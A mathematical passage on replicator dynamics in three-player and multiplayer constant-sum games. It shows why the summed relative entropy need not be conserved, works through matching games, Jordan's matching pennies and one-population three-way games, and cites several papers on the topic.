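$$u_3(d_1,d_2,p_3)=u_3(x_1,x_2,p_3)-u_3(x_1,p_2,p_3)-u_3(p_1,x_2,p_3)+u_3(p).$$

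This is the change in player 3's payoff when players 1 and 2 leave equilibrium together and player 3 keeps to the equilibrium mix, beyond the changes caused by each leaving alone. If this joint effect lowers player 3's payoff, players 1 and 2 together gain the same amount, and $L$ rises.

In a two-player game, an equilibrium mix earns the value of the game no matter what the opponent does. A third player weakens this guarantee. If one player deviates, the other two players' equilibrium mixes still earn the same total, because whatever one of them loses the other gains. But if two players deviate together, they can change what the third player's equilibrium mix earns.

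The extra term is either zero for all deviations or takes both signs. Suppose one of its three pieces, say $u_3(d_1,d_2,p_3)$, is nonzero for some pair of deviations. If player 3 is at equilibrium, then $d_3=0$ and the other two pieces vanish, so reversing player 1's deviation while keeping player 2's the same reverses the sign of $dL/dt$. Halving both deviations divides $dL/dt$ by four without changing its sign, so $L$ rises at some states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium and falls at others. In a three-player constant-sum game, the summed relative entropy is therefore either conserved or not a Lyapunov function.

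### A three-player game in which the term vanishes

Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, derive the two-player conserved quantity for agents who learn by reinforcement. They then state that its analogue is constant for any number of agents whenever the game is zero-sum and has an interior equilibrium. This does not follow, because the extra term need not be zero. Their three-agent example does not reveal the problem because the term is zero in that case.

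In that example, the Even-Odd interaction, agents X, Y and Z each show heads or tails. X and Y win if the number of heads is even, and Z wins if it is odd. The payoffs depend jointly on all three coins, so this is a three-way interaction. In equilibrium, everybody shows heads half the time. If any one player does so, an even and an odd number of heads are equally likely whatever the other two do, and all expected payoffs are zero. So if two players deviate together while the third stays at equilibrium, the third's expected payoff doesn't change. If the stakes are also zero-sum, for instance with X and Y each playing for one dollar and Z for two, then $L$ is constant.

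The game in Sato and colleagues' simulation has stakes of 0.5 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.3 for Z, so it is not zero-sum. Let $Q$ be the probability of an even number of heads minus that of an odd number. The relative entropies $D_X$, $D_Y$ and $D_Z$ then change at the rates $0.5Q$, $0.2Q$ and $-0.3Q$. The weighted sums $3D_X+5D_Z$ and $3D_Y+2D_Z$ are constant, although the unweighted sum of all three is not. Two conserved quantities in a three-dimensional state space confine play to a curve, which is consistent with the periodic orbits that Sato and colleagues report. The game is harmonic, meaning that suitably weighted gains from deviating add up to zero at every outcome.

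So a three-way interaction does not by itself destroy the conserved quantity. The extra term is nonzero only if the joint behaviour of two players matters to the third.

### The three-player matching game

Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024) analyse such a game in detail in *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*. Players X, Y and Z each choose one of the same $m$ actions. Among players who choose the same action, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

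| Outcome | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the same action | $\varepsilon$ each | $3\varepsilon$ |
| Exactly two choose the same action | $a$ to the winner, $b$ to the loser, $c$ to the player left out | $a+b+c$ |
| All three choose different actions | $c$ each | $3c$ |

Winning is the best result and losing the worst, so $b<c<a$ and $b<\varepsilon<a$. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of three companies that each choose among $m$ markets, where buyers prefer X's product to Y's, Y's to Z's and Z's to X's. They also suggest the Japanese honeybee, the Japanese hornet and the European honeybee, which compete for territory in $m$ patches and displace one another in a cycle.

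Three combinations of the payoffs determine the dynamics:

- $\alpha=\varepsilon-c$ is what a player gains by joining two others who already match, compared with staying out.
- $\beta=a-b$ is the difference between winning and losing.
- $\gamma=a+b-2c$ is what two players gain in total by matching each other, compared with both being left out.

Choosing each action with probability $1/m$ is always an equilibrium. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the three players have identical mixed strategies in every equilibrium, and that everyone playing the same single action is an equilibrium exactly when $\alpha\ge0$.

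### Two actions

With two actions, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the players' probabilities of the first one, and let $h_X=x-\tfrac12$, $h_Y=y-\tfrac12$ and $h_Z=z-\tfrac12$ be their leanings towards it. X's equation becomes

$$\dot x=x(1-x)\,\big[\alpha\,(h_Y+h_Z)+\beta\,(h_Y-h_Z)\big],$$

and those of Y and Z follow by moving every letter one place round the cycle. The $\beta$ part makes X follow Y, whom X beats, and avoid Z, who beats X. The $\alpha$ part makes X follow both of them if $\alpha$ is positive and avoid both if it is negative.

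The parameter $\gamma$ has dropped out. If Y and Z choose different actions, X matches one of them, so X receives the average of $a$ and $b$ plus or minus $\beta/2$. The average is the same for both of X's actions, so it does not affect X's choice. Changing $\gamma$ alone therefore produces a strategically equivalent game.

Fujimoto and colleagues follow two functions along trajectories. The first, $G$, is the quantity that Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed to be constant in two-player zero-sum games. For the replicator dynamics it equals the summed relative entropy $L$ to the even mix, plus a constant. The second is the probability that all three players choose the same action, minus its value at the even mix:

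$$V=xyz+(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)-\tfrac14=h_Xh_Y+h_Yh_Z+h_Zh_X .$$

Their two theorems for this game rest on the formulas

$$\dot V=\alpha\big[x(1-x)(h_Y+h_Z)^2+y(1-y)(h_Z+h_X)^2+z(1-z)(h_X+h_Y)^2\big],\qquad \dot G=2\alpha V .$$

The $\beta$ terms cancel in both formulas because of the cyclic order. In $\dot G$, for example, they sum to $h_X(h_Y-h_Z)+h_Y(h_Z-h_X)+h_Z(h_X-h_Y)=0$. The bracket in $\dot V$ is positive at every interior state except the even mix, so at those states $V$ rises if $\alpha$ is positive and falls if $\alpha$ is negative. With $\tfrac12$ in place of factors such as $x(1-x)$, the theorems also hold for gradient ascent, another learning rule in the same family.

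When $\alpha$ is nonzero, play can never return near its starting point, because $V$ would then have to return near its starting value. The flow still preserves volume, so the condition that fails must be the one requiring play to stay bounded.

### Cycling, matching and a heteroclinic cycle

For their simulations with two actions, Fujimoto and colleagues set $a=1$, $b=-1$ and $c=0$, so that $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0$, and gave $\varepsilon$ the values 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Since $c=0$, $\alpha$ takes the same values. They drew the starting points at random and computed the trajectories in steps of 0.02. Each value of $\varepsilon$ gave a different kind of long-run behaviour, as their theorems predict. To compare the three from a single starting point, suppose X begins by playing the first action with probability 0.8 while Y and Z mix evenly, which makes $V=0$.

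If $\alpha=0$, both $V$ and $G$ are constant. Every state in which the three players use the same mix is then an equilibrium, and each of these equilibria has its own conserved relative entropy. Therefore $xyz$ and $(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$ are separately constant, here at 0.2 and 0.05. As $x$ falls from 0.8, $z$ rises, and $y$ reaches its minimum of 0.39 when both are at 0.71. Then $z$ peaks at 0.8 with $x$ and $y$ at 0.5. Next $y$ peaks, and then $x$.

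If $\alpha=0.1$, $V$ rises from zero, and all three players end up choosing the first action almost all the time. They cannot end up on the second because the sum of their leanings, $h_X+h_Y+h_Z$, starts at 0.3 and can never pass through zero. The square of this sum equals $h_X^2+h_Y^2+h_Z^2+2V$, which is positive as long as $V$ is not negative and the players are away from the even mix.

If $\alpha=-0.1$, $V$ falls from zero towards its minimum of $-\tfrac14$. $V$ takes this value only where one player is certain to choose the first action and another is certain to choose the second. These states form a loop of six edges on the cube of all mixes. From the corner $(0,0,1)$, where only Z plays the first action, the players switch actions one at a time in the order Y, Z, X. After each has switched twice, play returns to this corner.

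At each corner, two players match and the third is left out. The loser of the matched pair then switches to match the third player, whom it beats. At $(0,0,1)$, for instance, X and Y match and X wins, so Y switches to match Z.

This loop is a heteroclinic cycle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors when losses exceed prizes, and play slows down as it approaches it. The rates near a corner give the amount of slowing. A player who has just switched becomes more certain of the new action at the rate $\beta$ while play stays near that corner and at the rate $|\alpha|$ near the next one. Near the one after that, the same player becomes less certain at the rate $\beta$ and then switches back. The lengths $T_n$ of successive stays therefore satisfy, approximately,

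$$T_{n+1}=T_{n-1}+\frac{|\alpha|}{\beta}\,T_n .$$

With $\alpha=-0.1$ and $\beta=2$, each stay eventually lasts about 2.5 per cent longer than the one before, so each round of six stays lasts about 16 per cent longer than the previous round.

From this starting point, $G$ rises for both nonzero values of $\alpha$ because $V$ soon takes the same sign as $\alpha$, which makes $2\alpha V$ positive. From other starting points, $G$ can fall at first. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the players begin at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, then $V=-0.09$ and $G$ initially falls at 0.018 per unit of time. $G$ rises once $V$ becomes positive.

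A linear approximation near the even mix shows why neither sign of $\alpha$ makes it stable. A leaning that all three players share grows at the rate $\alpha/2$, while differences among their leanings shrink at the rate $\alpha/4$ and rotate, with a period of about 7.3 units of time when $\beta=2$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the shared leaning shrinks and the differences grow. The differences have two dimensions and the shared leaning has one, so the rates add up to $\alpha/2-2\times\alpha/4=0$, as volume preservation requires.

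- With positive $\alpha$, differences die out while the shared leaning grows. Only starting points on a certain surface lead to the even mix.
- With negative $\alpha$, the shared leaning dies out and differences grow. Players who begin with identical mixes keep them identical and do reach the even mix, but almost every other start leads to the heteroclinic cycle.

### Is the sum of the payoffs to blame?

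The simulated games with nonzero $\alpha$ are not constant-sum. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the payoffs sum to 0.3 when all three players match and to zero otherwise. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the conserved quantities of a constant-sum game are "no longer robust" under three-player interaction, but these simulations alone leave open the possibility that $G$ changes only because the total payoff does.

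That reading is wrong, and the reason is that $\gamma$ does not matter with two actions. All three players cannot choose different actions when there are only two, so the game is constant-sum whenever the remaining two totals are equal, that is, when

$$3\varepsilon=a+b+c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \gamma=3\alpha .$$

One example is $\varepsilon=0.1$, $a=1.15$, $b=-0.85$ and $c=0$, for which the payoffs always sum to 0.3. These payoffs have $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, as in the simulation, and differ only in that $\gamma$ is 0.3 instead of zero. The trajectories are therefore the same, and play still converges to matching although the game is constant-sum and has an interior equilibrium. The theorem $\dot G=2\alpha V$ is Fujimoto and colleagues' result, and applying it to these payoffs takes a short additional calculation.

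The two versions of the game differ only by payments that don't affect the dynamics. In the constant-sum version, each player receives an extra 15 cents whenever the other two choose different actions, which exactly offsets the variation in the total payoff.

This example also provides a check on the extra term. Suppose X mixes evenly. If Y and Z match, X earns 0.1 or nothing with equal probability, so 0.05 on average. If they choose different actions, X earns 1.15 or −0.85, which averages 0.15. Y and Z match with probability $\tfrac12+2h_Yh_Z$, so X's expected payoff is

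$$0.15-0.1\,\big(\tfrac12+2h_Yh_Z\big)=0.1-0.2\,h_Yh_Z .$$

The joint effect of Y and Z on X is therefore $-0.2\,h_Yh_Z$, or $-2\alpha h_Yh_Z$ in general. Adding the corresponding effects on Y and Z and reversing the sign gives $2\alpha(h_Xh_Y+h_Yh_Z+h_Zh_X) = 2\alpha V$, which matches the theorem.

Suppose Y and Z both play the first action with probability 0.7 while X still mixes evenly. Y's relative entropy rises at the rate 0.084, because favoring the first action helps Y beat Z. Z's falls at the rate 0.076, and X's does not change. In a two-player game the rise and the fall would be equal. Here they differ by 0.008, which is exactly the drop in X's expected payoff, from 0.1 to 0.092. If Z instead plays the first action with probability 0.3, X gains 0.008 and $L$ falls at that rate.

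This constant-sum game is a counterexample to the general statement by Sato and colleagues. Fujimoto and colleagues also describe $G$ as known to be conserved in zero-sum games, citing Mertikopoulos and colleagues. But the theorem they cite covers only two-player games and polymatrix games whose separate two-player games are all constant-sum, with or without rescaled payoffs. According to Legacci and colleagues, the only other games known by 2024 to have a constant of motion were certain games with a min-max structure.

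### Can different weights restore the conserved quantity?

For rescaled two-player games, unequal weights on the two relative entropies restored the cancellation. Weights do not help here. Let the three relative entropies have positive weights $w_X$, $w_Y$ and $w_Z$. In the rate of change of the weighted sum, the terms containing $h_Xh_Y$ add up to

$$\big[w_X(\alpha+\beta)+w_Y(\alpha-\beta)\big]\,h_Xh_Y ,$$

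which vanishes only if $w_Y$ is $(\beta+\alpha)/(\beta-\alpha)$ times $w_X$. By the same calculation, $w_Z$ must exceed $w_Y$ by this factor, and $w_X$ must exceed $w_Z$ by it. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, the factor is about 1.105. Once round the cycle, $w_X$ would have to be 1.35 times itself. The requirement can be met only if the factor is 1, and so only if $\alpha=0$.

The calculation also shows that the proof fails because each pair of players gains jointly when both lean the same way and $\alpha$ is positive. The cyclic order only determines how the two divide the gain. Fujimoto and colleagues call $\alpha$ a three-player interaction, but with two actions, X's incentive is the sum of one part that depends on Y and another that depends on Z, so no three-way interaction influences any player's choice. The third player matters because the total can stay constant only if someone loses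 what the pair gains. X loses what Y and Z jointly gain, whichever action X chooses.

### Three or more actions

With three or more actions, all three players can choose differently, so the game has three payoff totals, $3\varepsilon$, $a+b+c$ and $3c$, which are equal only if $\alpha=\gamma=0$. Every pair then plays its own zero-sum game, in which the winner gains $\beta/2$ relative to being left out and the loser loses $\beta/2$. These payoffs are polymatrix, so the effect of two players' joint deviation on the third is the sum of their separate effects, and the extra term is zero.

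In this case there are several conserved quantities. For each action $k$, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log x_k=\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(y_k-z_k)-\sum_j x_j(y_j-z_j)\Big].$$

When we add the corresponding equations for Y and Z, the right-hand sides cancel. The product $x_ky_kz_k$ is therefore constant for every action $k$, so the probability that all three players choose action $k$ never changes. The summed relative entropy is a constant minus the average of the logarithms of these products, and $V$ is the sum of the products minus $1/m^2$, so both are also conserved.

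Conservation thus holds whenever the matching game with three or more actions is constant-sum. It also holds for some games that are only strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game. If $\alpha=\gamma$ but neither is zero, the players' total payoff is $3c$ plus $\alpha$ for every matching pair. Suppose each player also pays $\alpha$ whenever the other two match. The total is then $3c$ at every outcome, and the trajectories do not change because no player's payment depends on their own action. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $a=1.05$, $b=-0.95$ and $c=0$, each player pays ten cents whenever the other two match.

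This game is constant-sum for any number of actions, and its summed relative entropy is not conserved. Let $S$ be the expected number of matching pairs minus its equilibrium value of $3/m$. Multiplying out the general formula for the matching game gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\gamma S+(\alpha-\gamma)\Big(3V-\frac{S}{m}\Big),$$

which is simply $\alpha S$ when $\alpha=\gamma$. The sum rises when the players match more often than in equilibrium and falls when they match less often. With two actions, $S=2V$ and the formula reduces to $2\alpha V$.

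For the remaining parameter values, no such payments can make the total payoff constant, so any change in $L$ occurs in a game that is not constant-sum. Fujimoto and colleagues simulated nine combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ with three actions, of which only $\alpha=\gamma=0$ is constant-sum. They kept $c=0$ and $\beta=2$, again set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, 0 or −0.1, and set $(a,b)$ to $(1.1,-0.9)$, $(1,-1)$ or $(0.9,-1.1)$, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.2, 0 or −0.2.

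When $\gamma=0$, the behaviour resembles that of the two-action game. The proof for this case gives $\dot V$ as $\alpha$ times a sum of three variances. X's, for example, is the variance of $y_kz_k$ when $k$ is drawn from X's mixed strategy. The sign of $\alpha$ therefore still determines whether $V$ rises or falls.

When $\gamma$ is positive, two players gain overall from competing with each other. In the simulations, one of the three actions dies out, and the players then behave as in the two-action game. They end up matching if $\alpha$ is positive, oscillating if it is zero, and near a heteroclinic cycle if it is negative.

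When $\gamma$ is negative, the players avoid one another, and for $\alpha\le0$ the runs look like those with $\gamma=0$ and negative $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is positive, the two effects conflict. In the simulation $V$ first falls as the players spread out over the actions, then rises as they gather on one of them, so $V$ is not a Lyapunov function here either. Whether the players end up together or apart depends on where they start.

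## Why can constant-sum games with more players behave like almost any game?

In the matching game, the total payoff can stay constant only if one player loses what the other two jointly gain. We can make any two-player game constant-sum in the same way, by adding a third player whose payoff offsets the combined payoff of the original two. The original two play exactly as before, so a constant total restricts the dynamics very little once there is a third player.

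### An added player

Adding a fictitious player who receives minus the sum of the other players' payoffs makes any game zero-sum. The added player's behaviour doesn't affect the others' payoffs, so the original players' replicator equations stay the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this device in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* to extend their theory of zero-sum games to all other games.

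The added player can mix between two actions that don't affect any player's payoff. Both actions always earn the same, so their probabilities stay constant, and any probabilities are possible in equilibrium. The three-player game therefore has an interior equilibrium if the original two-player game has one. It then meets both conditions of the two-player theorem, constant sum and interior equilibrium, but its summed relative entropy changes exactly as in the original game.

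In the partnership version of matching pennies, both players win a dollar when the coins agree and lose a dollar when they differ. Adding a third player who pays out two dollars when the coins agree and collects two when they differ makes the game zero-sum, but the first two players still drift towards showing the same face with near certainty.

Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game is a more dramatic example. Each of two players picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 wins a dollar by picking the same number as player 2, and player 2 wins a dollar by picking the number after player 1's, with 1 following 3. Nobody wins at the other three outcomes. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number with probability 1/3. Linearising the replicator equation there gives the four eigenvalues $\pm\left(\tfrac16\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{6}i\right)$, so small deviations grow at rate 1/6 in two dimensions and shrink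 at the same rate in the other two. As *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts, play converges to a cycle of six outcomes under many learning rules, including the replicator dynamics.

The six outcomes are the only ones at which somebody wins. An added player who pays the winnings loses two thirds of a dollar on average at the equilibrium, but nearly a dollar once play is close to the cycle. Play also slows down as it goes around the cycle. Comparing the actions' cumulative payoffs shows that each stay near an outcome eventually lasts $r$ times as long as the previous one, where $r^3=r^2+1$, so $r\approx1.47$.

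### Which games can payments make constant-sum?

Some games can be made zero-sum without an added player, through payments among the existing players, where no player's payment depends on that player's own action. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call these games "zero-sum equivalent" and give an exact test for them. For each of the $n$ players, pick two actions $a_i$ and $b_i$, which gives $2^n$ outcomes. Add up the players' total payoff over these outcomes, with a plus sign if an even number of players use their $a$ action and a minus sign if an odd number do. The game is zero-sum equivalent if and only if this sum is zero for every choice of the actions $a_i$ and $b_i$.

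Payments cannot change the alternating sum. A payment to player $i$ is the same whether $i$ plays $a_i$ or $b_i$, so it enters once with each sign and cancels. The converse is easiest to see with two players. If the test holds, the total payoff $U$ satisfies

$$U(s_1,s_2)=U(t_1,s_2)+\big[U(s_1,t_2)-U(t_1,t_2)\big]$$

for any fixed pair of actions $t_1,t_2$. The first term does not depend on player 1's action, so player 1 can pay it. The bracket does not depend on player 2's action, so player 2 can pay it, and the new total is zero. With three players, the total splits in the same way into pieces that each ignore at least one player, and that player pays the piece.

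The test constrains a smaller share of a game's incentives as the number of players grows. A player with three actions has two independent payoff differences for each combination of the other players' actions. The following numbers are the counts of these differences and of the test's independent conditions in games with three actions per player.

| Players | Payoff differences that fix the incentives | Conditions for zero-sum equivalence |
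|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 54 | 8 |
| 4 | 216 | 16 |

Payments cannot make the total constant in some three-player games. In the Even-Odd interaction with stakes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 0.4 when the number of heads is even and −0.4 when it is odd. All eight terms of the alternating sum are 0.4, so the sum is not zero and no payments can make the total constant.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that a game is zero-sum equivalent whenever each player's payoff is independent of at least one player's strategy. The same holds if each payoff is a sum of such terms, so every polymatrix game with three or more players is zero-sum equivalent, whatever its two-player games look like. However, the zero-sum game produced by adding the payments is usually not polymatrix, because the payments make one player's payoff depend jointly on what two others do.

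Hwang and Rey-Bellet apply this to games with private information. When player 1 does not know whether player 2 wants to coordinate or compete, the two possible versions of player 2 can be treated as separate players. Player 1's expected payoff is then a sum of two terms, each of which does not depend on one version's strategy. The game is therefore zero-sum equivalent, even if one version shares player 1's interests completely.

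They also show that a game with three or more players can be both zero-sum equivalent and a potential game without being trivial. Suppose two players always earn the same payoff $v(s_1,s_2)$, and a third player's choices affect no one's payoff. If the third player also receives $v$, the game is one of pure common interest, and if the third player receives $-2v$, it is zero-sum. Every player has the same incentives in both games. Their economic example is an oligopoly in which three firms choose how much to produce and the price falls linearly with total output. If firms 1 and 2 produce $s_1$ and $s_2$, each lowers the other's revenue by $\beta s_1s_2$, where $\beta$ is the amount the price falls per unit of output. Paying firm 3 $2\beta s_1s_2$ offsets these losses, and the losses within each of the other two pairs can be offset in the same way by paying the remaining firm.

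In a two-player game that belongs to both classes, each player typically has a strictly dominant strategy, one that does better than all their others whatever the opponent does. Two-player zero-sum equivalent games also typically have a single equilibrium. The three-player game in which two players try to match and the third player's payoff offsets theirs has several, because the pair can both play heads, both play tails or both mix evenly in equilibrium.

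### Jordan's matching pennies

The added player has nothing to decide, but games in which all three players make real choices aren't necessarily better behaved. J. S. Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, published in 1993, is a counterexample.

In Jordan's game each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Success earns a dollar and failure costs one. The total is 1 at six outcomes and −3 at the other two, so the game is not constant-sum. Each player's payoff ignores one of the others, however, so payments can balance it:

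- Player 1 pays a dollar when players 2 and 3 match and receives one when they differ.
- Player 2 receives a dollar when players 1 and 3 match and pays one when they differ.
- Player 3 pays a dollar when players 1 and 2 match and receives one when they differ.

| Outcome (players 1, 2, 3) | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the payments |
|---|---|---|
| HHH or TTT | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 2, −2 |
| HHT or TTH | 1, −1, 1 | 2, −2, 0 |
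| HTT or THH | −1, 1, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| HTH or THT | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The balanced game is zero-sum and its only equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly. Let $h_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads minus one half. Whether or not the players make the payments, the equations are

$$\dot h_1=4x_1(1-x_1)h_2,\qquad \dot h_2=4x_2(1-x_2)h_3,\qquad \dot h_3=-4x_3(1-x_3)h_1 .$$

Near the equilibrium each factor $4x_i(1-x_i)$ is close to 1, which leaves $\dot h_1=h_2$, $\dot h_2=h_3$ and $\dot h_3=-h_1$. A solution proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$ needs $h_2=\lambda h_1$, $h_3=\lambda^2h_1$ and $-h_1=\lambda^3h_1$. Hence $\lambda^3=-1$, and the eigenvalues are

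$$-1\quad\text{and}\quad \frac12\pm\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,i .$$

The eigenvalue −1 belongs to the line $h_1=-h_2=h_3$, and play that starts on this line converges to the equilibrium. Play from any other starting point spirals away. Near the equilibrium, each turn takes about 7.3 units of time and multiplies the deviation by about 38. The three eigenvalues sum to zero, as volume preservation requires.

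The formulas for the matching game extend this result beyond the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If we swap the names of player 2's two faces, every player wants to differ from one particular neighbour, and the equations become those of the two-action matching game of Fujimoto and colleagues with $\alpha=-2$ and $\beta=2$. Their assumptions on the payoffs narrowly exclude this case, since the player left out would have to earn as much as a winner, but their formulas for $\dot V$ and $\dot G$ are algebraic identities and still hold. In Jordan's original labels, $V$ is the probability of HTH or THT, the outcomes at which all three players lose, minus one quarter. $V$ falls everywhere except at the equilibrium. The summed relative entropy changes at the rate $-4V$, so once $V$ is negative, the entropy keeps rising and play moves toward the boundary.

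Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, worked out where play goes. It approaches the heteroclinic cycle through the six outcomes at which two players win and one loses:

$$\text{HHH}\to\text{HHT}\to\text{HTT}\to\text{TTT}\to\text{TTH}\to\text{THH}\to\text{HHH}.$$

At each outcome, the loser switches next. With $|\alpha|=\beta$, the matching game's rule for successive stays makes each stay last about as long as the previous two combined, so the ratio of successive stays approaches the golden ratio, 1.618. Each full round of six stays therefore takes about 18 times as long as the round before.

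Time averages consequently never settle. *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* (Gaunersdorfer, 1991) shows that near attracting heteroclinic cycles, almost all time averages spiral towards the boundary of a polygon instead of converging. In Jordan's game the polygon has six corners. At the end of a long stay near HHH, the three players' average probabilities of heads are about 0.50, 0.69 and 0.81. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, whose average is about 0.50, so player 3 is indifferent at that moment and about to switch. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer prove that the best-response dynamics approach the same polygon. They find the same agreement between time averages and best-response dynamics in rock-paper-scissors and in Shapley's game, and Hofbauer and colleagues describe it as a heuristic principle that holds for many games.

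The payments also affect comparisons of the players' total earnings under replicator play and at equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies a version in which each player wants to differ from the previous one and earns 1 for succeeding with heads but $M$ for succeeding with tails. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads with probability $1/(M+1)$, and the three players together earn $3M/(M+1)$. When $M$ is large enough, replicator play from almost every start approaches the six-outcome cycle, where they together earn $M+1$. With $M=9$, they earn 10 on the cycle and 2.7 at the equilibrium.

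The proof uses two functions in place of relative entropy to the equilibrium. When the total payoff $W$ is below its equilibrium value, the function is $W$ itself, which rises. When $W$ is above that value, the function is the product $\prod_i x_i^M(1-x_i)$, which swaps the two equilibrium weights. Its logarithm changes at the rate $3M-(M+1)W$, which is negative exactly when $W$ exceeds its equilibrium value, so play moves to the edge.

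Kleinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that learning can do much better for the players than equilibrium. But each payoff ignores one player, and subtracting it from that player's payoff makes this game zero-sum too, without changing the trajectories. The total payoff is then always zero, so the improvement depends on payoff terms to which no player responds.

### One population meeting in threes

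A single population has no separate role for an added player, but its members can meet in threes and share the balancing among themselves. Let $A$ be any payoff table for pairs. When members with strategies $i$, $j$ and $k$ meet, pay the one with strategy $i$

$$f(i;j,k)=\frac{a_{ij}+a_{ik}}2-\frac{a_{jk}+a_{kj}}2 .$$

Each member earns the average of what the pairwise game would give against the other two, and pays the average of what those two would earn from each other. The payoff does not change if $j$ and $k$ trade places, so the game is symmetric. Written out, twice the total is

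$$(a_{ij}+a_{ik}-a_{jk}-a_{kj})+(a_{ji}+a_{jk}-a_{ik}-a_{ki})+(a_{ki}+a_{kj}-a_{ij}-a_{ji})=0 ,$$

since every entry appears once with each sign. Against two random members of a population with shares $x$, strategy $i$ earns $(Ax)_i-x\cdot Ax$ on average. That is exactly the bracket in the replicator equation of the pairwise game, and the average payoff is now zero. The two games therefore have the same trajectories, although $A$ can be any table at all.

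For rock-paper-scissors with a prize of $w$ and a loss of $l$, the rule produces a simple game for three:

| Moves of the three members | Payments |
|---|---|
| All the same, or all different | None |
| One move beats the two others | The winner receives $w$, half from each loser |
| Two moves beat the third | The loser pays $l$, half to each winner |

This game is zero-sum for any $w$ and $l$, but unequal stakes make the population spiral in or out, as they do in the pairwise game. For a single population, a zero-sum game therefore guarantees volume preservation only when members meet in pairs.

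Griffin, Feng and Wu (2023), in *Spatial Dynamics of Higher Order Rock-Paper-Scissors and Generalisations*, reached the same equations through ecology. They wanted a model in which waves of the three species chase one another through space. In the pairwise game, such waves occur only if losses exceed prizes. The average payoff is then negative, and if payoff measures reproduction, the population dies out. So they added three-way payoffs, with positive parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that keep the average payoff at zero in every state.

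Comparing coefficients shows that their equation without movement is the pairwise equation with $w=1+2\alpha$ and $l=1+2\beta$. The eigenvalues at the even split have real part $(\beta-\alpha)/3$. Griffin and colleagues prove that travelling waves exist when $\beta>\alpha$, which is when the even split would be unstable if nobody moved. Their simulation uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1.5$, equivalent to a prize of 3 and a loss of 4.

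### Bystanders and changing payoff tables

The three-player payoff can also be read as a sum of transfers between pairs, where the size of each transfer depends on the third player. In a trio, $j$ pays $i$ half of $a_{ik}-a_{jk}$, which is how much better $i$ would do than $j$ against $k$. Likewise, $k$ pays $i$ half of $a_{ij}-a_{kj}$. These two payments sum to $f(i;j,k)$.

This reading extends to larger groups. Suppose members play any symmetric game in groups of $d$. Now form groups of $d+1$. For each pair of members, consider what each would earn in the original game with the remaining $d-1$ members, and let the one who would earn less pay the other $1/d$ of the difference. Each payment goes from one member to another, so the payoffs sum to zero. A strategy's average payoff in the new game is its average payoff in the original game minus the original population average. Subtracting the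 same amount from every strategy's payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, so every symmetric game with $d$ players has the same replicator dynamics as some constant-sum game with $d+1$ players.

Averaged over a random bystander, the transfers in the three-player game form a two-player table with entries $(Ax)_i-(Ax)_j$. The table is zero-sum, but its entries change with the population. This is the connection with the theorem of Yin and colleagues that every polynomial replicator system has a zero-sum table with entries that depend on the state. For a constant table they use a slightly different formula. Split $A$ into a symmetric part $S$, with entries $(a_{ij}+a_{ji})/2$, and a remainder $\Omega$, with entries $(a_{ij}-a_{ji})/2$. Their table has the entries

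$$(Sx)_i-(Sx)_j+\Omega_{ij},$$

and it reduces to $A$ itself when $A$ is already zero-sum.

One example is a three-strategy game of common interest, in which two members earn a dollar each if their strategies differ and nothing if they agree. In the corresponding zero-sum table, strategy $i$ earns $x_j-x_i$ against strategy $j$, so the rarer strategy wins. The corresponding three-player game is odd one out, where a member whose strategy differs from that of a matching pair collects fifty cents from each of the two. Relative entropy to the even split falls at a rate equal to the squared distance from that split, so every interior population converges there.

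The general theorem also limits the degree of the entries the table needs. Let $g_i(x)$ be the growth rate of strategy $i$, and suppose these rates are polynomials of degree $d+1$. A table with entries $g_i-g_j$ would work, but those entries may also have degree $d+1$. Yin and colleagues prove that entries of degree $d$ suffice. Their proof first treats rates that satisfy $\sum_i x_ig_i(x)=0$ for all real vectors $x$, not only for shares that add up to one. Such rates are sums of simple transfers, in which strategy $i$ gains $x_j$ times some product of shares and strategy $j$ loses $x_i$ times the same product. The proof then reduces the general case to this one.

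An entry of degree $d$ can be read as an average over $d$ random bystanders, so, by the theorem and the transfers, every replicator system whose growth rates have degree $d+1$ is also the replicator system of a symmetric constant-sum game with $d+2$ players. Ordinary pairwise games have growth rates of degree 2, so the constant-sum game needs three players. A biologist who observes only how the shares change therefore cannot tell whether the species compete or cooperate, the practical problem that motivates Yin and colleagues.

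### A limit cycle with three strategies

Pairwise games with three strategies have no limit cycles, so the three-player games built from them have none either. In *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, Griffin and Wu obtain one by adding payoffs from meetings in threes to pairwise rock-paper-scissors. The pairwise prize is $w=1+a$ and the pairwise loss $l=1+b$. The additional payoffs to a rock player, with the other two moves treated alike, are:

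| The other two members | Additional payoff to rock |
|---|---|
| Two scissors | $\alpha w$ |
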